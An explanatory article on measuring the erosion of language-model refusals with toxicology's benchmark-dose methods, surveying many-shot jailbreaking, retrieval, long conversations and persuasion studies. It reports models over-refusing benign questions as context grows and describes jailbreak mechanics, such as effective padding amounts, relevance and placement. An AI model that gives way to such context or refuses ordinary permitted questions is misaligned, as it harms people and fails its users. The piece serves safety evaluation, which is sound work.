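# Measuring how language models' refusals weaken as context accumulates: dose-response methods

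## Refusal under added context, and the terms borrowed from toxicology

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but how reliably a model refuses depends on the other text in its input. In several experiments, models that refused a request on its own answered the identically worded request when examples or documents came before it. Dose-response methods, which toxicologists use to study poisons, can measure how much compliance increases with the amount of added text, and how much text can be added before the loss of refusals becomes serious.

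In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models released in 2023 or 2024. They asked each question once on its own and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on their own and 9.2% with the documents attached. Most of the documents were harmless. One described how police use GPS trackers to monitor vehicles, and a model turned it into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave very few unsafe answers either way.

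Examples can have the same effect as documents. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes a prompt that begins with invented exchanges, in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, and ends with the question the attacker wants answered. After a handful of exchanges, the model still refused. After a very large number (the researchers went up to 256), it was much more likely to answer. Only the amount of text before the final question changed between tests.

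### What fills the context

A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the latest message. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. According to Anthropic, it was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, about the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take a million or more, the length of several long novels. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports tests at 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, so experimenters can now use a very wide range of doses.

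In in-context learning, a model picks up patterns from its context without any change to its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. For example, a model given a few French words with their English translations, then a French word alone, will supply the English. This ability makes models useful on new tasks, but it also lets them copy an assistant that answers everything. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats each example as evidence about which behaviour the situation calls for. It predicts that the model's behaviour will follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, changing slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off, and the experiments support this. Many standard curves in toxicology have the same shape.

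A model also learns to refuse earlier, in training. A new model has only learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on sample conversations, some of which show the assistant declining a request. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favour those that score well. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, after each of these stages. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples in the context made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. After preference optimisation, that effect was no longer detectable.

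All of this training shifts probabilities, which context can shift back. An and colleagues suspect that training doesn't match use, so a model that has learned to decline a dangerous question may not have learned to decline when told to answer from a set of documents. They offer this as a guess and leave the mechanism to future work.

Context often builds up without anyone attacking the model. Long conversations are the most familiar case, since the model receives the earlier messages again with every new one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as conversations grow. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later. OpenAI has since worked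 on this, and reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the safeguards still fail.

Context also comes from retrieval, which An and colleagues tested. Software searches a collection of documents and pastes the best matches into the context along with the question. Businesses use retrieval to base a chatbot's answers on their own files. Agents, which are models that carry out a task by calling tools such as a web search or a file reader, add context too. Each tool's output joins the context, so a long task can leave the model with far more tool output than instructions. In the agent experiments of *When Refusals Fail* (2025), performance had fallen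 sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with context windows of more than a million tokens. Refusal rates shifted in ways that were hard to predict, and rose for some models.

That rise is not unusual. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models harmful questions with different kinds of Wikipedia article. Unsafe answers were most common when one of the articles contained the answer. Articles on the same topic without the answer had mixed effects, and randomly chosen harmless articles produced the safest behaviour in all five models. So length alone did not weaken refusal in this test. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser warn against reading too much into a low rate of unsafe answers, because a model may fail to answer for lack of information. For example, a model given only articles about birds and arboretums may reply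 that "the documents do not cover this", which is little evidence of good safeguards.

*Prompt Design at Scale* gives a more extreme example, using harmless questions that rested on a false premise the model should have corrected. The share that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. A tester who counted only refusals of harmful requests might mistake a similar rise for improved safety.

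Earlier text can also make a model more cautious for good reason. An ordinary request may mean something different after a user has expressed an intention to hurt someone, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to account for this. Any method for measuring how context affects refusal therefore has to allow for changes in both directions.

### Four groups of rats

*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method that the European Food Safety Authority uses for chemicals in food. One of its worked examples is a two-year study in which researchers gave each group of 50 rats a different daily amount of a substance, then counted the rats with vacuoles (small cavities) in their thyroid cells. The last column of the table is calculated from these counts.

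| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Rats affected, of 50 | Share affected | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12% | none, by definition |
| 3 | 6 | 12% | 0% |
| 12 | 34 | 68% | 64% |
| 30 | 42 | 84% | 82% |

The dose is the amount of the substance, and the response is the share of animals with the adverse effect. Six rats in the first group had vacuoles without receiving any of the substance, so the background response is 12%. Extra risk is the increase in response above background, divided by the share of animals unaffected at dose zero: (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)), where P(d) is the response at dose d. At 12 mg, the extra risk is (0.68 − 0.12) / 0.88, or 64%.

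The older way to summarise such a study is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which researchers find no statistically detectable adverse effect. Here the NOAEL is 3 mg. Rats at that dose fared no worse than untreated rats, while the difference between 34 affected animals and 6 is far larger than chance would produce.

In the newer method, toxicologists decide in advance on a small but meaningful rise in the effect, called the benchmark response. For a yes-or-no effect, the usual default is 10% extra risk. In the rat study that means a response of about 21%, since 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.208. The benchmark dose, or BMD, is the dose at which a curve fitted to all four groups reaches that level. More and colleagues obtained a BMD of about 4.2 mg a day, with a 90% interval from 2.1 to 8.3. The lower end of the interval, 2.1 mg a day, is the BMDL. Below it,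 the extra risk is likely to be less than 10%. Regulators normally use the BMDL as the starting point for a limit because it allows for the uncertainty in the study's estimate.

### Why the benchmark dose replaced the NOAEL

The NOAEL has to be one of the tested doses. The rat study tested nothing between 3 mg and 12 mg, so even if adverse effects actually began at 7 mg, the NOAEL would still be 3 mg. Without the 3 mg group, the study would have no NOAEL. A fitted curve can give an estimate between the tested doses, but it also has little data to support it where there is a gap, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is almost four times the lower.

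Weak experiments cause a worse problem. Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) point out in *use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* that small groups and insensitive methods can detect only fairly large effects, so they tend to produce higher NOAELs. Suppose the rat study had used five animals in each group and found the same proportions, rounded to whole rats: 1, 1, 3 and 4 affected. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would find no significant difference between any dosed group and the untreated one. The NOAEL would then be 30 mg, ten times higher, which would lead to a more permissive limit for the same substance.

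In the benchmark dose method, poor data usually make a substance look more toxic. Testing fewer animals widens the confidence interval, which lowers its lower bound, the BMDL. The BMDL may then fall far below the true benchmark dose, as More and colleagues acknowledge, and a very wide interval may make it unfit for use.

A dose can have an effect and still be the NOAEL. If six of 50 rats are affected in both the dosed and control groups, an ordinary 95% interval still allows for a true rise of up to about 13 percentage points. More and colleagues report that, across many studies of yes-or-no effects, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10%. Setting a NOAEL also requires judgement about which responses count as adverse. Hardy and colleagues describe how a joint committee of the UN's food and health agencies and a European panel reached different decisions on this for the veterinary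 drug ractopamine.

### From rats to requests

In studies of refusal, a shot is one example exchange in the context, and a turn is one message in a conversation.

| In the rat study | In a test of refusal |
|---|---|
| A rat | A harmful test request |
| The substance | The added context |
| Milligrams per kilogram per day | Tokens, shots, documents or turns |
| Vacuoles in the thyroid | Compliance: the model does not refuse |
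| The untreated group | The same requests with nothing added |
| 12% affected at dose zero | The compliance rate at dose zero |

The model corresponds to the strain of rat in a toxicology study. A result for one model may not hold for another, as the gap between Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows.

The NOAEL has the same weakness here as in toxicology, because it depends on how many requests are tested. Suppose a model given 50 harmful requests answers one with no added context and four with 50,000 tokens of it. The difference is not statistically significant, so 50,000 tokens would count as a dose without observed harm. At the same rates, a set of 1,404 requests (the number Dai and Patel used) would yield about 28 answers and 112, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Developers who want to advertise a long "safe" context therefore have an incentive to test as few requests as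 possible.

A tester can put the same request to a model at every dose, because the model's weights do not change between trials. This isn't possible with a rat in a toxicology study, which receives one dose for two years and cannot then be tested again at another. Dai and Patel asked all 1,404 requests in every condition, with two random selections of examples each time. This design shows which requests switch from refusal to compliance, and it ensures that no condition gets harder requests than another. It also complicates the statistics, because some requests are easier to refuse than others whatever the context. Their main regression used about 42,000 answers for each model, but those answers carry less information than answers to 42,000 different requests would.

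The other difference is that an attacker may choose the dose. A limit on a food contaminant assumes that people eat normally and aren't trying to reach the harmful amount, much like ordinary users in long conversations. An attacker can fill the whole context window and choose the order of its contents. In three of the four models that Dai and Patel tested, harmful examples had the most effect when they came right before the final request. Anthropic also found that combining many examples with other known attacks shortened the prompt an attacker needed. A benchmark dose measured with one kind of text is therefore unreliable against an attacker who can use another. Capping the context window would limit the dose, and Anthropic called it the simplest way to prevent the many-example attack entirely, but it would also stop everyone else from using long inputs.

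The mathematics is not specific to chemicals, and More and colleagues say the method could reasonably be used in other fields, provided that the response moves in one direction as the dose rises and that the effect is a change relative to background. Compliance can easily meet the second condition. Whether it moves in one direction needs checking for each model and each kind of context, because refusal has often increased with added context.

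Parts of this programme already exist. Dai and Patel come closest, with a logistic curve fitted to the numbers of harmful and harmless examples:

logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

Here P is the probability that the model complies, and logit P is its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. Dai and Patel used the curve to test whether β₂ differs from zero, that is, whether harmless examples have any effect, and not to find a dose. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a fitted curve for in-context learning more generally. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) varies context length up to 64,000 tokens across 15 leading models, and in some tests scatters fragments of the harmful aim through the text. Townsend (2026), in *Formula Predicts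 When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, reports on a mathematical model of tipping points from George Washington University, for predicting when a chatbot will go wrong during a conversation.

No published study of refusal appears to complete the analysis by fixing a benchmark response in advance, solving a fitted curve for the dose that produces it, and reporting the BMDL. These steps are routine in toxicology but are still only a proposal for language models.

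## Choosing what counts as the dose

A tester can measure the dose of added context in tokens, examples, documents or conversation turns, or as a share of the context window. These quantities tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. If a tester keeps adding 64-token question-and-answer pairs and compliance rises, the cause could be the number of pairs or the amount of text. The two can be varied separately, since 128 pairs of 64 tokens each fill 8,192 tokens, and so do 16 pairs of 512 tokens each.

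More data of the same kind would not settle it. Let N be the number of pairs, s the length of each pair and L the total length, so that L = N × s. Suppose that length and number both affect the log-odds of compliance:

logit P = α + β_L log L + β_N log N

Here α is a constant, and β_L and β_N are the strengths of the two effects. Since log L = log N + log s, this is the same as:

logit P = α + (β_L + β_N) log N + β_L log s

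If every pair has the same length, s never changes, and a tester can estimate only the sum β_L + β_N. Dai and Patel's curve is a function of the number of examples and has no term for their length, so its slopes combine the two effects. To separate them, a tester has to vary the length of the examples as well as their number.

### Tokens, windows and items

Tokens are the most general unit, because they apply to any text. They also determine what an attack costs. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, worked out how an attacker with a fixed token budget should divide it between longer attempts and more attempts. About 1,000 tokens of harmless padding per attempt worked best with a total budget of 10,000 tokens, and about 10,000 worked best with a budget of 50,000.

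But a token count doesn't capture how a system processes the text. Some systems save computation by using an encoder, a separate network that condenses the context into fewer units for the main model to process. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested two kinds of encoder and found that both substantially weakened refusal of harmful prompts, while the models still refused almost no safe ones. Compressed and uncompressed contexts therefore need separate dose-response curves. These results don't show that shorter contexts are more dangerous, because an encoder changes the system as well as the length.

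Measuring dose as a share of the context window is like measuring a drug in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which toxicologists do to compare animals of different sizes. It would be a good unit if models tended to fail at a similar fraction of their capacity, but there is little evidence that they do. Some agents in *When Refusals Fail* deteriorated when their context windows were a tenth full or less.

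Once a conversation outgrows the context window, the number of messages overstates how much context the model has. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) notes that the original ChatGPT lost access to the earliest exchanges after only a handful. In such a system, the hundredth message comes with far fewer than a hundred messages of context.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that each example works as a piece of evidence about how to behave. If so, it makes sense to count examples. Counting documents is harder to justify because they vary so much in length. An and colleagues used five paragraphs as their five documents, but another tester might use five annual reports.

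### Length against the number of examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested context length and the number of examples separately. They built three sets of harmful examples that each filled about 128,000 tokens: 128 long ones, 512 of medium length and 2,048 short ones. They then gave models increasing amounts of each set, followed by a harmful request.

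There were 50 such requests, all clearly harmful. Kim and colleagues discarded any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered without examples. They ran each condition five times with the examples in a different random order, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were harmful, which it did with about 96% accuracy in a check. The main experiments covered six open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. These are the compliance rates for the largest Llama model, Llama-3.1-70B, with the number of examples in brackets:

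| Total length in tokens (approximate) | Long examples (1,000 tokens each) | Medium examples (250 tokens each) | Short examples (64 tokens each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% (1) | 34% (4) | 73% (16) |
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

At 128,000 tokens, the sets of short, medium and long examples had nearly the same effect, even though one set contained 16 times as many examples as another. When each set contained 128 examples, the effects differed widely, and the model complied with 88% of requests after the long examples, 4% after the medium ones and 68% after the short ones. Kim and colleagues concluded that context length matters more than the number of examples.

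The middle of the table fits that conclusion less well. At 8,000 tokens, compliance was 68% with short examples and 2% with medium ones, so length alone would have predicted compliance poorly. The gap may be due to the number of examples or to their content. Kim and colleagues sorted existing examples by length, so the short and long sets contain different questions and answers.

The rates are also uncertain. With 50 requests, an observed rate of 68% is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 79%. Kim and colleagues report a spread of under three percentage points, but it reflects only the effect of reordering the examples. The differences between 80%, 85% and 88% in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

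### Three phases

In the same table, compliance falls and then rises again. Kim and colleagues describe an early weak point at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, a decline in compliance, and a rebound near the maximum length. With medium examples, Llama-3.1-70B's compliance went from 3% at zero examples to 49% at two, 0% at sixteen and 85% at 512. A curve that only rises cannot describe this pattern, and a tester who stopped at 64,000 tokens would have concluded that a long context was safer than a short one.

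The early weak point depended on the instructions at the top of the prompt. Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot with two that encouraged the model to comply with anything, and all three phases appeared clearly only with those two. They used one of them, a role-playing instruction, for the rest of their experiments, including those in the table. With the ordinary instruction, Llama-3.1-70B complied with at most 6% of requests up to 64,000 tokens, then with 78% at 128,000. Its early weakness therefore came from the combination of the examples and an instruction encouraging compliance, while the rebound also occurred with the ordinary instruction.

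Not every model rebounded. With the ordinary instruction and 128,000 tokens of harmful examples, compliance was 92% in Qwen2.5-7B, 22% in Qwen2.5-14B, 4% in Qwen2.5-72B and zero in the two smaller Llama models. Kim and colleagues doubled the dose at each step and tested nothing between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so their results don't show at what length compliance jumped in the models where it did.

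It is also unclear whether 128,000 tokens matters as an absolute length or because it was the limit for these models. Kim and colleagues ran some of the same tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose window holds at least a million tokens. Its compliance peaked at 46% with four harmful examples and was 31% with 512, the largest dose. This is what one would expect if a nearly full window caused the rebound, but one model is weak evidence, and Gemini differs from the other models in many ways besides window size.

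### The same length with different text

Kim and colleagues also kept the length the same and changed what filled it. They used harmless examples, an equal mix of harmful and harmless ones, a single example repeated many times, meaningless Latin-like filler, and essays by the investor Paul Graham. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, again with the role-playing instruction:

| What filled the context | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
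|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 4% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless examples | 90% | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 29% | 2% | 2% | 68% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 19% | 21% | 5% | 79% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 52% | 68% | 32% | 85% |
| Meaningless examples | 61% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Meaningless prose | 47% | 56% | 28% | 95% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 15% |

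Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples generally worked at least as well as harmful ones in the Llama models, and they suggest that the examples teach a model to answer questions in general rather than harmful questions in particular. Training may explain why harmful examples did so little at moderate lengths. Meta reported making Llama 3.1 more resistant to attacks with many harmful examples, and in a version of Llama-3.1-8B without the later training, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones. Perhaps the training made the model more resistant to harmful examples but left harmless ones at least as effective as before.

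Kim and colleagues overstate their results when they call context length the primary factor. At 8,000 tokens, compliance ranged from 2% to 91% depending on the text. Harmless examples produced far more compliance than harmful ones at 2,000 tokens, but far less at 128,000. A study that compared them at only one length could have found either type more effective.

The choice of examples can matter even when they are all harmful. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any topic, but large differences at particular lengths. In Llama-3.2-3B, 256 examples about privacy led to 100% compliance, while 256 about crime led to 32%. Compliance was 84% with four privacy examples and zero with eight. Reordering the examples barely changed these rates, so the drop probably depended on which examples the researchers had added.

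Shah and colleagues found that harmless padding weakens refusals more when it is relevant to the harmful request. They took 80 harmful requests and generated harmless educational passages from the keywords in each. With enough of this text, the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled rose from 23.7% to 58.8%. Unrelated web code of the same length had much less effect.

The position of the harmful request also affected compliance. In prompts of 20,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B complied most often when the request came before the padding, and less and less often as the researchers moved it towards the end. The prompts' length and content stayed the same, so a dose measured in tokens or documents would not change.

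### Turns in a conversation

Turns are the natural unit for a chatbot, but each turn adds several things at once. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had each of three open models talk to a copy of itself that played a user with a harmful aim, involving either specialised medical advice or weapons. A separate safety classifier judged 85–100% of the models' first replies safe. That share fell to 38–61% by depth 11 and 15–44% by depth 101.

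Depth here is the position of a message in the conversation, counting both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Counting only the model's replies would give about half the dose for the same conversation. More than half of the decline came within the first six replies.

Salmani and Lewis point out that other things changed as the number of turns grew. The user's text and the model's own replies, including any unsafe ones, accumulated in the context, and the user's requests changed from turn to turn. The classifier rated more of the user's messages safe as the conversations went on, which suggests that blunter requests did not cause the decline, though a user can still pursue a harmful aim with mild wording.

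*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes 540 conversations in which one model spent five turns trying to get another to write an essay against a scientific consensus. The persuading model got most of its essays by the third turn. On Holocaust denial, its success rate stayed at or near zero through all five turns. These rates are cumulative, so a conversation counts as a success at every turn after the essay is written, and the curve can never fall. Salmani and Lewis scored each reply separately, so their curves could fall. The two methods would produce different dose-response curves from the same conversations.

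Other conversation studies find that the effect of history varies from model to model. *Automating Deception* compared attacks on seven models with and without the earlier conversation. The history raised the attacks' success rate by as much as 32 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT models but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *PrivDrift* (2026) measured whether models leaked a user's secrets after the conversation had moved to other topics. The length of the detour was only weakly associated with leaks in three models (0.07 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). More forceful persuasion increased leaks in one model and reduced them in another.

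### Neutral and persuasive conversations

The strongest challenge to using length as the dose comes from the abstract of a 2026 paper on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models had to protect confidential data in the developer's instructions from a user trying to extract it. Adding up to 843,000 tokens of text in a single message caused no loss of safety, and neither did 300 turns of neutral conversation totaling 210,000 tokens. But 300 turns of persuasive conversation, totaling only 44,000 tokens, caused what the abstract calls full erosion.

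The two conversations had the same number of turns, and the harmless one was almost five times as long, so neither turns nor tokens can explain the difference. A further test found no erosion when persuasive messages were mixed at random into neutral conversation, whether they made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the messages. The abstract attributes the effect to a coherent persuasive narrative.

This finding is still preliminary. The single-message test used three runs per condition, so a model that failed 63% of the time would still show no failures about one time in twenty. If all 90 or so calls were pooled, a failure rate of about 3% would give the same one-in-twenty chance. But that assumes the calls were independent and equally likely to fail, which is unlikely across three models and several lengths.

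The result does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues, who tested open models from 2024, mostly with an instruction that encouraged compliance, and asked for harmful information rather than confidential data. Their largest rises came when the context window was nearly full. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and finding out which would require an experiment that used the same models and requests for both kinds of context.

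*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* gives some idea of how newer models respond to length. In one condition, the researchers hid a plainly worded harmful request in unrelated text. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses fell from 100% with no added text to 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, falling from 100% to 55%. Splitting the same requests into fragments had a far larger effect on the average, lowering it to between 52% and 60% even with no added text. Llama-3.1-70B rebounded only beyond 64,000 tokens, so the test could have missed a similar rebound in these models.

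### A design that separates the causes

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors, which shows the effect of each factor and whether that effect depends on the others. To study persuasion, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School crossed three models, six substances, seven persuasion techniques and two types of prompt. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, or 126,000 in all. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* crossed three context lengths with four ways of presenting each of 100 requests.

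No published study of refusal appears to cross length, content, number of items and distance from the final request. The following design would do so for a model with a context window of about 128,000 tokens. The values are only suggestions.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Length of the added text | 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 tokens |
| Number of items | 8 or 32 |
| Content | Harmful examples, harmless examples or meaningless examples |
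| Distance from the final request | None, or 32,768 tokens |

That makes 36 combinations. Each item's length is the total length divided by the number of items. It ranges from 64 tokens (32 items in 2,048 tokens) to 4,096 (8 items in 32,768), so the design can estimate β_L and β_N separately. Where possible, the tester would write long and short versions of the same examples to avoid comparing different questions.

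Distance is harder to isolate, because putting filler between the examples and the request also lengthens the context. Padding every prompt to the same total, here 65,536 tokens, keeps the length constant while the distance changes. In the "none" condition, all of the filler comes before the examples. In the other condition, 32,768 tokens of filler come after the examples and any remainder comes before them.

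The filler may affect refusal too, as meaningless prose did in Kim and colleagues' work. The design therefore needs the bare request as a control, plus three controls that add only filler, at 8,192 tokens, at 65,536 and near the limit of the context window. With these four controls and 200 harmful requests, the experiment would take 8,000 answers and about half a billion input tokens per model. Testing only some of the combinations would reduce these numbers, but that usually means assuming that the factors don't interact, and Kim and colleagues' results show that length and content can interact strongly.

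For conversations, the tester can replay fixed transcripts that end with the same request, so that the model's own earlier replies don't differ between conditions. Neutral and persuasive transcripts should have the same number of turns and tokens. A third version could shuffle the persuasive exchanges to test whether coherence matters, while keeping almost every word the same. Replays don't capture how real users adapt to each answer, so live conversations would still need a separate test.

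Tokens of added text are the best main unit for reporting dose, because they allow comparison between examples, documents and conversations. Studies should name the tokenizer they used, since different models divide the same text into tokens differently. Kim and colleagues used the Llama-3.1-8B tokenizer to measure all their sets of examples. Studies should also report the number of items, their typical length, their content, their distance from the final request, the total input length and the size of the model's context window. Studies of conversations should count user messages and model replies separately.

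## Choosing the response, the controls and the sample

After setting the dose, a tester has to choose what to count as the response. The obvious measure is the compliance rate, which can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A model that has lost track of a request may produce something that isn't a refusal, and a confused model may decline a task it would normally attempt. The tester needs controls and more than one measure to tell these cases apart.

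### Four measures of the response

| Response | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Whether the model declines | Whether an answer that isn't a refusal gives any real help |
| Judged harmful content | Whether the answer contains what the request asked for | Whether a safe answer was a refusal or a failed attempt |
| Task completion score | How much of a harmful task an agent carries out | Why the agent stopped, and any harm outside the scoring rules |
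| Log-probability of a harmful answer | Small shifts in the model's tendencies, before its answers change | Harmful answers in other words |

Measuring a refusal rate requires a rule for counting answers that are partly refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four levels (full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), then merges them into two for analysis. Merging simplifies the statistics, but if added context turned many full refusals into partial ones, the refusal rate would stay the same. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a separate label for unusable answers. This is particularly helpful with long contexts, where a model may produce garbled text that is neither a refusal nor help.

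In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu and colleagues had a judge score each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful aim, and counted only a 5 as unsafe. This avoids treating vague answers as harmful, but it puts a dangerous partial answer in the same category as a refusal.

A tester can measure the log-probability of a harmful answer even if the model never gives it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a particular answer is. Suppose added context raises the chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A test with 50 requests would still find no harmful answers about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while the log-probability would have risen by 4.6. However, the tester has to choose the wording of the answer in advance, and that wording may become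 more likely only because the context contains text in a similar style. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities. The measure is best used alongside the compliance rate.

### Errors by the judge

The judge is usually another language model, and its mistakes alter the dose-response curve. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of compliant answers that it labels as compliant. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of refusals that it labels as refusals. If P is the true compliance rate, the judge will report the following rate, according to a standard formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

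P_obs = q₁P + (1 − q₀)(1 − P)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a model complies with 1% of requests at dose zero, the measured background response is 5.85%. It is this high because nearly all the answers are refusals and the judge mislabels 5% of refusals as compliance. If added context raises true compliance to 20%, the measured rate is 22%. The true extra risk is 19.2%, but the measured rates give 17.2%.

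This also distorts the benchmark dose. For a benchmark response of 10% extra risk, the tester should look for the dose at which true compliance reaches 10.9%. Using the judge's figures, the tester would look for a reported rate of 15.3%, which the model reaches only when true compliance is 12.1%. The benchmark dose would be too high, and a limit based on it would be too permissive.

Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

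P = (P_obs + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction is least reliable when the background is low, as it usually is for refusal. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the reported rate is below the judge's false positive rate. If the judge in the example reported 3%, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. One way to avoid this is to include the formula for P_obs in the curve fit, so that P stays between 0 and 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge does little better than chance.

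To estimate q₀ and q₁, people have to label a sample of answers by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing this sample to narrow the final confidence interval. When the background is low, most of the sample should be refusals. In the example, an error of one percentage point in q₀ shifts the corrected background by about 1.2 points, compared with about 0.01 points for the same error in q₁.

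A judge that misses most compliant answers can make a model look safe at every dose. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In a rough calculation, a reported rate of 10% from such a judge implied a true rate of 29% to 56%, and a reported rate of zero put no upper limit on the true rate.

The examples so far assume that the judge's error rates are the same at every dose. If they vary, they can create a dose-response curve where none exists. Suppose true compliance stays at 1%, but long contexts make the model's refusals ramble, and the judge's false positive rate rises from 5% to 10%. Reported compliance would rise from 5.85% to 10.8%. People therefore need to label answers from every dose and every model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-5 often declined by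 proposing a harmless alternative, which their usual judge, GPT-4.1-nano, failed to recognise as a refusal. They switched to a stronger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes. Garg and colleagues report an agreement of 0.88 between two AI judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Native speakers who checked the main judge's labels agreed with it about as closely in four Indian languages, but only at 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so a human check needs to cover many different prompts as well as many answers.

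The final interval should reflect uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for an AI judge that compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. The researchers resampled the papers with replacement 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A refusal study could do the same with requests instead of papers, refitting the dose-response curve each time.

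### When a model loses the task

For a model to do harm, it has to find the request, decide not to refuse, and then succeed. If f is the share of requests that it finds and understands, r the share of those that it refuses, and c its success rate on the rest, then:

harm = f × (1 − r) × c

Only r concerns refusal, but a long context can change all three. Hadeliya and colleagues measured both refusal and ability in agents. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent has simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account, to carry out tasks involving fraud, disinformation and other harms. They chose the easiest version of its 44 public test tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that most failures would be due to the context.

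They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, either before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. The agents also attempted harmless tasks. These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding increased | Performance on harmless tasks |
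|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

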